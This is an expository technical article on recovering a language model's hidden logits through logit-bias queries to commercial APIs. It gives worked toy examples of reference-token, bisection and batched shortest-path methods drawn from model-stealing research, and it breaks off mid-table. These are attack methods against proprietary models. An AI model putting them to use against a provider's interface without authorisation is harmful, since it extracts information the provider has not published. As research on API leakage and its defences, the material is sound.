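# Using logit biases to recover a language model's hidden logits from its top token

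## Logits, added biases and the token an interface returns

A large language model generates text one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments and punctuation marks. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine which token comes next. Companies that sell access to a model usually hide the logits, but some of their interfaces let users add a number, called a logit bias, to the logit of a token they choose. By observing which token the interface returns under different biases, a user can work out the differences between the logits, which is most of the hidden information. The logits are worth recovering because they reveal facts about a model that its provider has not published, as *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed.

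### From scores to a token

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model computes its logits in two steps. The layers before the last turn the prompt into a hidden vector of length h, the hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies that vector by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives one logit per token, z_i for token i. The vocabulary is much larger than h. The paper's LLaMA examples have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192, and GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

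The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The results are all positive and sum to 1, and a token with a higher logit always has a higher probability.

Given the prompt "Once upon a", a model with a toy vocabulary of four tokens might compute logits of 5.0 for "time", 3.5 for "midnight", 2.0 for "hill" and −1.0 for "spoon". The first two columns of numbers below show these logits and their softmax probabilities. The last two show the logits and probabilities after a user adds 2 to the logit of "midnight".

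| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit after the bias | Probability after the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| time | 5.0 | 78.4% | 5.0 | 37.0% |
| midnight | 3.5 | 17.5% | 5.5 | 61.0% |
| hill | 2.0 | 3.9% | 2.0 | 1.8% |
| spoon | −1.0 | 0.2% | −1.0 | 0.1% |

The model can draw the next token at random from this distribution. A temperature T controls how random the draw is by dividing every logit by T before the softmax. At T = 2 the unbiased probability of "time" falls from 78% to 57%, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 95%. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the token with the highest score, called the top token. When T is exactly 0, interfaces return the top token without a random draw, which is called greedy decoding.

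A logit bias b_i is a number that the user attaches to token i for one query. According to OpenAI's API reference, the service adds it to the token's logit before selecting a token. OpenAI's help page *Using logit bias to alter token probability with the OpenAI API* illustrates an ordinary use. Given "Once upon a", a model will very likely continue with "time". If the user blocks that word with a bias of −100, the model continues with "midnight dreary" instead. The user has to apply the bias to two tokens, because "time" with a leading space is a separate token. In the toy vocabulary, a bias of 2 on "midnight" is enough to make it the top token, with a score of 5.5 against 5.0 for "time".

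### What one answer reveals

Suppose the interface uses greedy decoding and returns only the top token. Without a bias, the toy model returns "time". It would do so whether the logit for "time" led by 0.01 or 50, and however the other three tokens ranked. A user therefore can't learn the size of the lead or the order of the other tokens from this output, even by repeating the query.

The missing information concerns distances. Let token 0 be the winner of the unbiased query, and call it the reference token. The logit gap of any token i is its distance from the reference token:

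d_i = z_i − z_0

No gap is positive, since no token scores higher than the reference token. In the toy vocabulary the gaps are 0 for "time", −1.5 for "midnight", −3 for "hill" and −6 for "spoon".

If the user now raises token i alone by b_i, the reference token keeps its score and stays ahead of all the others, so only two outcomes are possible. Token i wins exactly when z_i + b_i is greater than z_0, which is the same as

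b_i > −d_i

When the two sides are equal, the interface's tie-breaking rule decides. A biased query therefore compares a hidden number with one the user chooses. "Midnight" loses with a bias of 1.4 and wins with a bias of 1.6, so two queries place its gap between −1.6 and −1.4. In general, the user knows that the gap lies between alpha_i and beta_i, and the interval's width, w_i = beta_i − alpha_i, measures the remaining uncertainty. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) builds a complete recovery procedure on this comparison. The procedure searches for the smallest bias that makes a token win, which equals the token's distance from the top logit.

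An interface restricts each bias to a range from −B to B, so a token whose gap is below −B cannot become the top token through its own bias alone. The interface may also cap the number of tokens that a user can bias at once. Within that cap, a single query can probe N tokens besides the reference token. If the interface returns token k, the user learns that z_k + b_k is at least as large as z_j + b_j for every other token j.

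### Why only the gaps are recoverable

These comparisons depend only on differences between logits, so an outside observer cannot detect a constant added to all of them. Adding 100 to each of the four toy logits, for example, gives 105, 103.5, 102 and 99. This multiplies every exponential in the softmax formula by exp(100), which cancels between the numerator and denominator, so the probabilities do not change. The biased winners do not change either, because both sides of every comparison increase by 100.

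Could a sufficiently clever choice of biases get around this? In exact arithmetic it could not. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, give the general argument. Two sets of logits that differ by a common shift produce the same reply to the first query, whatever it is. An observer who has seen the same reply has no reason to ask a different second question of one than of the other, and the second replies agree too. This continues for as long as the observer cares to go on, even if the observer picks queries at random. (Real hardware rounds its sums, and Chen and Gong found that rounding can expose the shift after all.)

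For a vocabulary of l tokens, only the l − 1 gaps between logits can be recovered, so one number has to be set by convention. Carlini and colleagues usually set z_0 to 0, so that each recovered logit is its gap from z_0. They sometimes require the exponentials of the logits to sum to 1 instead, which turns the logits into log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax probabilities.

The loss doesn't affect the model's probabilities, because the logit gaps d_i determine all of them: p_i = exp(d_i) / Σ_j exp(d_j). It matters more for recovering the output matrix. Chen and Gong point out that adding the same row of numbers to every row of that matrix shifts all the logits for a given prompt by the same amount. The amount can vary between prompts, but the probabilities never change, so two different output matrices can't always be told apart by their probabilities.

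Multiplying the logits, however, changes the effect of a bias. If every toy logit doubles, "time" remains the unbiased winner, but the gap of "midnight" grows to −3 and a bias of 2 no longer closes it. Unbiased greedy answers would never reveal this change because they don't show the scale of the logits. Adding a bias reveals it because the bias has a known size that can be compared with the gaps between logits.

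### How far a bias moves a probability

At temperatures above 0 the effect of a bias follows an equally exact rule. Let p be the probability of token i before the bias, and let S be the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. Then p = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_i) + S), and the odds of the token, meaning its probability divided by the probability of everything else, are

p / (1 − p) = exp(z_i) / S

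A bias b on token i alone multiplies exp(z_i) by exp(b) and leaves S untouched. The new probability q therefore satisfies

q / (1 − q) = exp(b) × p / (1 − p)

Taking natural logarithms gives the bias that moves the token from p to q:

b = log(q / (1 − q)) − log(p / (1 − p))

The token's log-odds rise by exactly the bias b, regardless of how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens. The formula assumes a temperature of 1. At another temperature T, an interface that adds the bias before dividing by T raises the log-odds by b/T.

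A token with a probability of one in a million has log-odds of about −13.8, and a token with a probability of one half has log-odds of 0. A bias of about 13.8 therefore raises a token's probability from one in a million to one half, and a further 4.6 raises it to 99%. In the toy vocabulary, the bias of 2 likewise multiplied the odds of "midnight" by e squared, or 7.39, from 0.212 to 1.567.

A given bias always multiplies a token's odds by the same factor, but the change in probability depends on how likely the token already was. A bias of 1 lifts a token from 50% to 73%, but lifts a token at one in a million to only about 2.7 in a million. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), which is about adapting a model with learned biases, also notes that the change in a token's probability depends on the preceding text. This also explains OpenAI's experience,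 described in its help page, with making the word "microwave" appear more often on a recipe site. A bias of 1 often failed to produce the word and a bias of 10 produced it too often, so they settled on 5. Biases of 1, 5 and 10 multiply the odds by about 2.7, 148 and 22,000. A bias of 100 multiplies them by a number with 44 digits, which makes the token almost certain to appear.

The rule for a single token needs care when the user biases several tokens at once, because S also changes. For any two tokens i and j, log(p_i / p_j) still rises by b_i − b_j.

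A token can become the top token before its probability reaches one half, because it only has to be more probable than each of the others. "Midnight" ties with "time" at a bias of 1.5, when each has a probability of 48.7% and the other two tokens hold the rest. It reaches one half at a bias of 1.55. The difference is small here because the toy model has so few alternatives. When probability is spread across a large vocabulary, the top token may have only a few per cent.

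### Sampling probability and winning probability

The p and q in the log-odds rule are sampling probabilities, meaning the chance that the model draws a given token from its softmax distribution. For example, a user who sends the unbiased toy query a thousand times at temperature 1 will receive "midnight" about 175 times.

Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the only uncertainty is in what the user knows about the gaps. Suppose the user knows that the gap of "midnight" lies between −4 and 0 and considers every value in that range equally likely. With a bias of 1, "midnight" becomes the top token if its gap is above −1, which has a probability of one quarter. With a bias of 2, the probability is one half. Each of these is a winning probability, the chance that a token will be the top token given what the user knows so far about the gaps. The true gap is −1.5, so a bias of 2 makes "midnight"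 the top token every time.

The log-odds rule does not apply to winning probabilities, which depend on the range of gaps the user still considers possible. The literature sometimes uses the same terms for sampling and winning. Carlini and colleagues write of "sampling" tokens at temperature 0, and the probability of 1/(N + 1) that their chosen biases give the reference token is its probability of winning under a uniform distribution over the possible gaps.

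### Three kinds of interface

What a user can learn from a query depends on how much the interface returns. Carlini and colleagues distinguish three cases.

The most informative interface returns the full logits. A single query then gives the score of every token, including the shift common to all of them, without any added bias. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model with such an interface and call it a strawman. They still found it useful to consider, because an attacker who has reconstructed the logits by a slower method can then proceed as if the interface had returned them.

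A more realistic interface in early 2024 accepted biases and returned log-probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. When Carlini and colleagues studied OpenAI's interface, it accepted biases on at most 300 tokens per query, each between −100 and 100. Providers have since changed their rules, but these limits explain why B = 100 and N = 300 recur in calculations about these methods.

The most restrictive of the three interfaces accepts biases and returns only a token. Carlini and colleagues included it because providers might adopt it in future. Morris and colleagues had already considered the same case, along with an even more restrictive one in which the user gets text but cannot add biases. With greedy decoding, that interface would reveal only which token has the highest unbiased logit at each step.

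Efficiency is usually measured in queries per logit, the number of calls to the interface divided by the number of logits recovered. An interface that returns log-probabilities gives several numerical measurements in one call. If it returns only a token, each call gives the result of a comparison, and the user has to work out each number from a series of these results.

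## Recovering logits when log-probabilities are also returned

When an interface accepts biases and returns log-probabilities for the K most likely tokens, a bias can bring an otherwise omitted token into that list. Most published calculations use K = 5.

The returned log-probability needs a correction, because a bias on one token changes the probability of every token. Let p_i be the probability of token i without any bias and q_i its probability after the biases. The interface returns

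log q_i = z_i + b_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j + b_j)

If the API returned only z_i + b_i, the user could subtract the bias and recover K logits per query. But each log-probability also includes a normalizing term that sums over the whole vocabulary, most of which the user can't see, and that changes with the biases in the query. The methods below differ mainly in how they remove this term.

### Comparing each token with a reference token

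The unwanted term is the same for every token in one reply, so it disappears when the user subtracts one returned log-probability from another. Carlini and colleagues use this by raising K − 1 tokens by the same large bias b and leaving the reference token alone. Since the reference token has the highest unbiased logit, it takes the one remaining place in the top K. The gap of each raised token is then

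d_i = log q_i − log q_0 − b

The earlier toy vocabulary has logits of 5.0 for "time", 3.5 for "midnight", 2.0 for "hill" and −1.0 for "spoon". Suppose the interface returns three log-probabilities and the user adds 10 to the logits of "hill" and "spoon", raising them to 12 and 9.

| Token | Score after the bias | Returned log-probability | Difference from "time" | Gap after subtracting 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
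| hill | 12.0 | −0.0496 | 7.0 | −3.0 |
| spoon | 9.0 | −3.0496 | 4.0 | −6.0 |
| time | 5.0 | −7.0496 | 0 | 0 |

This one query recovers both gaps. In general, a query that returns K log-probabilities recovers K − 1 gaps, so K = 5 gives four. At that rate, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries, according to *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Morris and colleagues had already published a version for interfaces that return two log-probabilities, which recovers one gap per query.

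To make the list, a token only needs a bias large enough to move it past every unraised token other than the reference token. In the example, any bias above 4.5 would bring "spoon" ahead of "midnight" and into the top three.

A bias much larger than necessary does little harm. Many programs store numbers as float32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. Chen and Gong give the spacing between neighbouring float32 values, which doubles at each power of two and is about 0.000008 between 64 and 128. Even with a bias of 100, rounding the returned log-probabilities to float32 changes a gap by less than 0.00001.

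The method can also give probabilities directly if the user knows the reference token's unbiased log-probability, log p_0, which one query without biases returns. The user adds this to the gap d_i to get log p_i = d_i + log p_0. For "hill", this is −3 − 0.2433 = −3.2433, or a probability of 3.9%.

All this assumes that the same query always produces the same reply. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs* found that OpenAI's interfaces did not behave this way. The paper models the service as a set of n slightly different versions of the output, with each query answered at random from one of them, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. Its solution is to leave two tokens unbiased in every query. The difference between their log-probabilities doesn't depend on the biases applied to other tokens, so the user can sort the replies by version using that difference. The second unbiased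 token takes up another place in the list of returned tokens. With K = 5 and four versions, the estimate rises from 25,000 queries to 133,000.

Carlini and colleagues also found a way to get more from each call. Recovering the output matrix requires logits for many different prompts, and a model that generates several tokens in one call computes a new set of logits before each of them. They therefore chose one token x and gave it a large bias b, so that the model would produce x over and over. Four other tokens received a smaller bias b′, large enough to bring them into the top five but too small to displace x. At every step the user can read the four log-probabilities beside that of x and correct for the two biases:

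z_i − z_x = log q_i − log q_x + b − b′

A call that generates m tokens yields 4m differences, four for each of m successively longer prompts. Ten generated tokens would give forty.

### Recovering K logits from K log-probabilities

The reference token occupies one of the K places in every reply, although the user learns nothing new about it. Carlini and colleagues describe another method that uses all K places for new tokens, and Finlayson derives an equivalent formula in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*. Instead of comparing new tokens with a reference token, this method uses the fact that the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary sum to 1. If the K returned probabilities sum to 0.99, the tokens outside the list share the other 0.01.

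Suppose the user raises K tokens by b and the interface returns exactly those K. Set the common shift so that the unbiased exponentials sum to 1, which makes exp(z_i) equal to p_i. After the bias, the sum of the exponentials has grown from 1 to

D = 1 + (exp(b) − 1) × Σ_j p_j

where the sum on the right covers only the K raised tokens. Each of them now has the probability q_i = exp(b) × p_i / D. Multiplying out gives one equation per token:

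exp(b) × p_i / q_i − (exp(b) − 1) × Σ_j p_j = 1

These are K linear equations in the K unknown probabilities p_i. Carlini and colleagues solve them by inverting a matrix, but there is a shorter route. Let Q be the sum of the K returned probabilities q_i. Each unknown p_i equals D × exp(−b) × q_i, so the unknowns sum to D × exp(−b) × Q. Substituting this sum into the definition of D leaves an equation with D as the only unknown, and its solution is

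D = 1 / (1 − (1 − exp(−b)) × Q)

The logarithm of p_i is therefore

log p_i = log q_i − b − log(1 − (1 − exp(−b)) × Q)

The user knows every term on the right-hand side. For K = 1, the formula is the log-odds rule in another form. Finlayson first derives it this way, dividing a single token's biased odds by exp(b) to get its original odds.

In the toy example with K = 2, applying the same bias of 10 to "hill" and "spoon" gives log-probabilities of −0.049649 and −3.049649. The two probabilities sum to 0.998939. The expression inside the last logarithm is 0.001107, whose logarithm is −6.8064, so the log-probability of "hill" is −0.0496 − 10 + 6.8064 = −3.2433. This matches the earlier result without using the reference token's log-probability.

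On paper the saving is modest. At K = 5 a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 20,000 queries instead of 25,000.

Carlini and colleagues extend the approach to queries in which tokens have different biases. Each returned log-probability still gives one linear equation in the exponentials of the logits. With one logit fixed at 0, a user needs at least l − 1 equations for a vocabulary of l tokens. A user with more equations can combine them in a least-squares fit, which reduces the effect of errors in individual replies.

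Finlayson's note also covers users who only want the most probable tokens. The user starts with the K tokens that the interface returns without a bias, then subtracts a penalty b from each of them so that the next K appear. If the known tokens have a total unbiased probability of P, each new token has

p_i = q_i × (1 − (1 − exp(−b)) × P)

This works well when P is not close to 1. It gets harder further down the list because the factor in brackets shrinks towards zero as P approaches 1. The user also has to penalise every known token in each new query. OpenAI allowed at most 300 biased tokens in early 2024, so the procedure would have stopped at 305 tokens for K = 5.

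### Why a large bias loses precision

The formula for K logits loses precision when the bias b is large. The raised tokens then get almost all the probability, so Q is close to 1, and exp(−b) is close to 0. As a result, the last logarithm contains 1 minus a number very close to 1. Subtracting nearly equal numbers removes the digits they share and leaves mostly rounding error, a problem called catastrophic cancellation.

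If we round the toy log-probabilities to four decimal places, giving −0.0496 and −3.0496, the formula gives "hill" a log-probability of −3.198 instead of −3.243. An input error of about 0.00005 therefore produces an output error of 0.045. With the same rounding, the reference-token method still gives a gap of −3.0000.

The problem grows with D, the factor by which the biases increase the sum of the exponentials. If all K returned log-probabilities are off by the same small amount, the results are off by about D times that amount. The table shows how quickly D grows when the user raises "hill" and "spoon" together.

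| Bias | Number inside the last logarithm (1/D) | Growth of a small error (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.022 | 46 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 904 |
| 15 | 0.0000075 | 134,000 |
| 20 | 0.00000005 | 20 million |

At a bias of 20, the number inside the logarithm is smaller than the gap of about 0.00000006 between 1 and the next float32 value below it. At a bias of 100, it is around 10^−42, far too small to recover by subtraction even in 64-bit arithmetic. The computed difference may then be exactly zero, and its logarithm minus infinity.

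However, the differences between the K tokens' logits remain accurate. In the rounded example, the result for "spoon" is also 0.045 too high, so the two tokens remain exactly 3 apart. The error is in the position of the raised tokens relative to the rest of the vocabulary, which depends entirely on the tiny probability left outside the list. The differences within each batch of K logits can therefore be accurate even when the batch is wrongly positioned relative to other batches. A reference token establishes the correct position, which is a good reason to give it one place in the list.

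*Logits of API-Protected LLMs* reports "severe numerical instability" in the K-logit method and recommends the reference-token version instead. Carlini and colleagues likewise found the K-logit method less precise in their tests. It even needed more queries per logit, because they sometimes had to adjust the bias and query again.

### Choosing a smaller bias

A smaller bias reduces the cancellation, but if it is too small, the token doesn't enter the list. "Spoon" needs a bias above 6 to enter the top two alongside "hill". A token with a gap of −20 needs a much larger one, and the user doesn't know the gaps in advance.

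Carlini and colleagues report two ways around this that other researchers had published. Chiu's program openlogprobs starts with a low bias across the vocabulary and collects the tokens that appear. It then raises the bias on the remaining tokens and repeats until it has covered them all. Likely tokens therefore never receive the large biases that only unlikely ones need.

Hayase and colleagues described the other remedy in a 2024 paper on generating adversarial prompts. It works on one token at a time and requires a rough estimate of the token's log-probability, which their application already supplied. They set the token's bias to the negative of that estimate.

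The log-odds rule explains why this works. If the estimate is exact, the bias is −log p, and the new log-odds are

log(p / (1 − p)) − log p = −log(1 − p)

Suppose the user chooses the bias to bring a token's sampling probability to about one half. If the token had probability p before the bias, its probability afterwards is q = 1/(2 − p), which is almost exactly one half for an unlikely token. A small error in the returned log-probability is multiplied by D = 2 − p in the recovered log-probability, so it at most doubles.

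For "hill", an estimate of −3.2 would give a bias of 3.2. This bias raises the token's probability from 3.9% to 49.9%, and the interface returns a log-probability of −0.6949. The formula then gives −3.2433, which is correct to four decimal places. The earlier attempt with a bias of 10 was wrong in the second decimal place.

The estimate doesn't need to be very good, but one that is too high is riskier than one that is too low. If it is too low, the bias is too large and some precision is lost. For example, an estimate that is 5 too low makes D about 149 for an unlikely token. If it is too high, the token may not reach first place, and an interface with K = 1 then returns the log-probability of a different token. For "hill" this happens once the estimate is above −3, only 0.24 higher than the true value. A larger bias is therefore safer when the estimate is doubtful.

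The same choice would work for several tokens in one query. If the user sets the bias of each of K unlikely tokens to minus its log-probability, each biased token gets the same weight as all the unbiased tokens combined, and so has a probability of about 1/(K + 1).

### One log-probability and biases of 0 or −1

Carlini and colleagues also examined an interface that returns only the top token's log-probability and requires every bias to be 0 or −1. They believed no practical service would be this restrictive. The methods above would fail on such an interface because users could not lift a hidden token into first place.

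Lowering a token's logit still slightly raises the top token's returned log-probability, because the probability that the lowered token loses goes to the other tokens. The size of the rise depends on how probable the lowered token was.

To derive the exact relation, set the unbiased exponentials to sum to 1 again, so that token t contributes p_t to the sum. A bias of −1 multiplies this contribution by 1/e, or about 0.368. The sum falls to 1 − (1 − 1/e) × p_t, while the top token's own exponential stays the same. Its log-probability therefore changes by

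log q_0 − log p_0 = −log(1 − (1 − 1/e) × p_t)

Solving for p_t gives

p_t = (1 − exp(log p_0 − log q_0)) / (1 − 1/e)

The paper's main text calls this result the token's log-probability, but the derivation in the appendix shows it is the probability itself. The user takes its logarithm and subtracts log p_0 to get the logit gap. One unbiased query provides the log p_0 used for every token, and each token then requires one more query.

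In the toy vocabulary, lowering the logit of "hill" by 1 raises the probability of "time" from 78.4% to 80.4%. The log-probability of "time" rises by 0.02499, and the formula uses this rise to give a probability of 3.9% for "hill". Lowering the logit of "spoon" by 1 raises the log-probability of "time" by only 0.00123. If the interface rounded log-probabilities to four decimal places, the user would see a rise of 0.0013 and overestimate the probability of "spoon" by about 6%.

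Most tokens in a real vocabulary are far less likely than "spoon". For a token with a probability of one in a million, the top token's log-probability rises by about 0.00000063. If that log-probability is between −2 and −1 (a top-token probability between 14% and 37%), neighbouring float32 values are about 0.00000012 apart, so the rise is 5.3 steps. Stored log-probabilities differ by whole numbers of steps, so the user sees a rise of either five or six. The estimate is then 0.94 or 1.13 in a million, even if the only error is the final rounding to float32. For a token with a probability of one in ten million, the rise is about half a step. The user sees either no change, which would imply a probability of zero, or one full step, which gives an estimate nearly twice the true value.

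A more negative bias would barely help. Even removing the token altogether frees only its original probability, p_t, which makes the signal at most 1.6 times as large as a bias of −1 does. A positive bias has no such limit. If the user raises token t by b but leaves it below first place, the top token's log-probability falls by log(1 + (exp(b) − 1) × p_t). For a token with a probability of one in a million, a bias of 13 produces a drop of about 0.37, more than half a million times the signal from a bias of −1. The weak signal therefore comes more from restricting biases to 0 and −1 than from reading a single log-probability.

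### When biases no longer affect the returned log-probabilities

Each of these methods needs log-probabilities that the interface computes after adding the biases. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their findings to OpenAI, the company instead began returning log-probabilities that biases do not affect.

Even when the returned log-probabilities don't include the bias, a user can recover a target token's log-probability if the bias still affects which token wins. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes the method. The user finds the smallest bias that makes the target token win by bisection, as Morris and colleagues did, and subtracts it from the top token's unbiased log-probability. (The paper's formula has a plus sign, but a positive bias has to be subtracted.) "Midnight" first wins at a bias of 1.5, so its log-probability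 is −0.243 − 1.5 = −1.743. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) likewise assume that users of OpenAI's interfaces can find any token's log-probability, because the interfaces accept a logit bias.

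## Recovering logits from the top token alone

When an interface returns only the top token, the user can still measure any logit gap that the biases can close, by choosing each bias based on earlier replies. The simplest procedure measures one gap at a time and halves the range of possible values with each query.

### Bisecting one gap

The user first sends the prompt without a bias, which identifies the reference token. Suppose the gap of token i lies somewhere between −B and 0, so that alpha_i starts at −B and beta_i at 0. Carlini and colleagues then repeat three steps:

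1. Bias token i alone by −(alpha_i + beta_i)/2, which would exactly close a gap at the midpoint of the interval.
2. If the interface returns the reference token, the gap is below the midpoint, so lower beta_i to the midpoint.
3. If the interface returns token i, the gap is above the midpoint, so raise alpha_i to the midpoint.

The search stops when the interval is no wider than a chosen tolerance ε, and the midpoint of the final interval is the estimate. The table shows the search for "spoon" in the toy vocabulary, with a true gap of −6 and B = 10.

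| Query | Bias on "spoon" | Score of "spoon" | Score of "time" | Token returned | Interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | time | −10 to −5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5 | spoon | −7.5 to −5 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 5.25 | 5 | spoon | −6.25 to −5 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 4.625 | 5 | time | −6.25 to −5.625 |

After t queries the interval has width B/2^t. The number of queries needed for a width of at most ε is therefore

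log2(B/ε)

rounded up to a whole number. With B = 100 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 14 queries per token. Each further halving of the tolerance costs one more query. (The proof in the paper has a sign slip. It has the reference token winning while the bias is smaller than z_i − z_0, which is never positive. The correct threshold is z_0 − z_i.)

Morris and colleagues use a version that doesn't need a starting range. They start with a small bias and double it until the token wins, then bisect below that value. With a starting bias of 1, "spoon" loses at 1, 2 and 4 and wins at 8, so four queries place its gap between −8 and −4. This version saves queries on tokens close to the top. A token with a gap of −0.3 wins at the first attempt, and seven more queries narrow its interval to less than 0.01, for a total of eight instead of 14. The published algorithm wastes one query on each token that needs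 doubling, because it resets the lower end of the search to zero and so first retests half the winning bias, which has already lost.

Morris and colleagues tried the procedure on a local copy of Llama 2 behind a simulated interface, as a step towards recovering hidden prompts. They point out that the searches for different tokens are independent, so a user can run them all at the same time. This saves time but doesn't reduce the number of queries. At 14 queries per token, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 1.4 million queries, compared with 25,000 for the reference-token method on an interface that returns five log-probabilities.

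For a single token, no choice of biases can reduce the worst-case number of queries below what bisection needs. A query that biases only token i has two possible replies, so t queries can distinguish at most 2^t possibilities, and bisection already distinguishes that many. To learn more per query, the user needs queries with more than two possible replies.

### Gaps beyond the bias limit

Bisection gives a misleading result when a gap lies below −B. The token never becomes the top token, so beta_i falls toward −B at each step and the final estimate is just above −B, however low the true gap is. One query with the full bias B guards against this by showing whether the token can become the top token.

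The user may still be able to measure a token's gap when it is between −2B and −B by also lowering the token's competitors. Suppose the toy interface allowed biases only between −4 and 4. Raising "spoon" by 4 gives it a score of 3, which is below the 5.0 of "time". Lowering "time" by 4 isn't enough, because "midnight" still has 3.5. If the user lowers "midnight" by 4 as well, "spoon" wins. The user can then hold the biases on "spoon" and "midnight" fixed and bisect the penalty on "time". "Spoon" starts to win when that penalty passes 2, so its gap is −(4 + 2) = −6.

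In a real vocabulary, many tokens might need lowering, and the cap on biased tokens limits how many the user can lower. The method fails completely when token i's gap is below −2B, because the reference token stays ahead even with token i raised by B and the reference token lowered by B. Token i then never wins, so its exact logit never affects a reply. Carlini and colleagues omit the details of the extended range because, for most models and the prompts they used, every gap was above −B.

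### Biasing several tokens in one query

Carlini and colleagues get more possible replies by raising a batch of N tokens together. They keep an interval for each gap and set every bias to minus the midpoint of its interval:

b_i = −(alpha_i + beta_i)/2

The reference token's gap is exactly 0, so its bias is also 0.

The reference token stays ahead of every token outside the batch, as it does when only one token is biased. Ignoring ties, the top token is therefore either the reference token or one of the N biased tokens, which gives N + 1 possible replies. With N = 1, the procedure is ordinary bisection.

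If the interface returns token k, then for each token j in the batch, and for the reference token,

d_k + b_k ≥ d_j + b_j

Rearranging puts the unknown gaps on one side and the known biases on the other:

d_j − d_k ≤ b_k − b_j

One reply gives N of these inequalities, one for each token that lost. How much they narrow the intervals depends on which token wins. If the reference token wins, then d_k and b_k are both 0 and the inequalities become d_j ≤ −b_j. Every gap in the batch is therefore at or below its midpoint, which eliminates the upper half of all N intervals.

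If a raised token k wins, comparing it with the reference token gives d_k ≥ −b_k, which removes the lower half of token k's interval. The other N − 1 inequalities only relate token k to the remaining tokens. They may not narrow any interval immediately, but the user keeps them because a later reply about token k can turn them into limits on the other tokens.

Covering a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 334 batches when N = 300. The user measures every batch against the same reference token, so the results can be combined without adjustment. Batches can run in parallel, but the queries within a batch must run one at a time because each set of biases depends on the previous reply.

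### Finding the tightest intervals

After several replies, the user has a long list of inequalities and wants to find the lowest and highest value each gap can take while satisfying all of them. Carlini and colleagues first describe this as a set of linear programs, which are problems of maximising or minimising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Because each inequality here limits the difference between two unknowns, they then recast the problem as one of finding shortest paths.

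The technique is standard in computer science. In *Introduction to Algorithms*, Indyk applies it to scheduling, where one job can't start until another has finished. In *Shortest Paths II*, Demaine and Leiserson (2005) draw a point for each unknown and an arrow, called an edge, for each inequality. An inequality x_j − x_i ≤ w becomes an edge from i to j with length w, which can be negative.

For the logit gaps, the points are the reference token and the N tokens of the batch. The initial range supplies two edges per token. Since d_i ≤ 0, there is an edge of length 0 from the reference token to token i, and since d_i ≥ −B, there is an edge of length B in the other direction. A query that returns token k then adds an edge from k to every other token j, with length

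b_k − b_j

If token k wins several queries, only the smallest value of b_k − b_j matters for each j, because it gives the strictest limit.

Each path through this graph from the reference token to token i gives an upper limit on d_i, found by adding the inequalities along its edges. For example, if one edge gives d_1 ≤ −2 and another gives d_2 − d_1 ≤ −3, adding them gives d_2 ≤ −5, where −5 is the length of the path from the reference token through token 1 to token 2. The shortest path gives the lowest upper limit.

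No tighter upper limit is possible, because all the gaps can equal their upper limits at once without violating any inequality. Each gap's upper limit is its shortest distance from the reference token. If an edge from k to j violated its inequality at these values, going to k and then along that edge would reach j by a route shorter than the shortest one, which is a contradiction.

Lower limits come from paths in the opposite direction. Adding the inequalities along a path from token i back to the reference token gives −d_i ≤ length, so the user takes the shortest such path and changes its sign. The two ends of the interval are

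beta_i = shortest distance from the reference token to token i

alpha_i = −(shortest distance from token i to the reference token)

A shortest path exists only if no closed loop has a negative total length, since going round such a loop repeatedly would keep shortening the path. Accurate replies can't produce a negative loop, because the true gaps satisfy every inequality, and adding the inequalities around a loop cancels the gaps and leaves 0 ≤ length. If a negative loop does appear, at least two replies contradict each other, and the assumption of one fixed set of logits has failed.

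Carlini and colleagues print the edge lengths with an error in the indices. Their formula is

c_jk = min (b_j − b_k)

with the minimum taken over queries that returned token k. In their own notation c_jk is the length of the edge from j to k, which is an upper limit on d_k − d_j. A win for token k, however, gives a lower limit on that difference. Suppose a bias of 5 on token 1 makes it beat the reference token. Its gap must be at least −5, but the printed formula gives c_01 = 0 − 5 = −5, which would mean that the gap is at most −5. The formula becomes correct if the minimum covers the queries that returned j instead of k. (The printed algorithm has another slip, since its starting set requires only that each gap be at most B. The proof and the later text use the intended range from −B to 0.)

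The calculation runs on the user's own computer and needs no queries. Carlini and colleagues use the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which starts with a distance of 0 for the reference token and infinity for all the others. It then checks each edge in turn and reduces a token's distance if the edge gives a shorter route. After N passes over all the edges, every distance is final. The graph has at most N(N + 1) edges, so the work grows as N cubed. For N = 300, that means about 27 million checks for the upper limits and the same number for the lower limits.

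According to Carlini and colleagues, this takes at most about as long as waiting for the interface to answer. They also found that a few passes starting from the previous distances give the intervals to high precision, because each reply changes only N edges. An exact update can also take less computation if the user stores the shortest distance between every pair of tokens. When token k is the top token, the reply adds only edges that leave k, and a shortest path passes through k at most once. The user therefore only needs to recompute the distances from k and check, for each pair of tokens, whether the path through k is now shorter than the stored distance. This work grows only as N squared.

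### An example with two tokens

Suppose a batch contains token 1, with a true gap of −3, and token 2, with a true gap of −7. The user knows only that both gaps lie between −10 and 0. The table shows the tokens' biased scores in four queries with midpoint biases. Scores are relative to the reference token, whose score is always 0.

| Query | Biases on tokens 1 and 2 | Biased scores of tokens 1 and 2 | Winner | Interval for d_1 | Interval for d_2 |
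|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 5 | 2 and −2 | token 1 | −5 to 0 | −10 to 0 |
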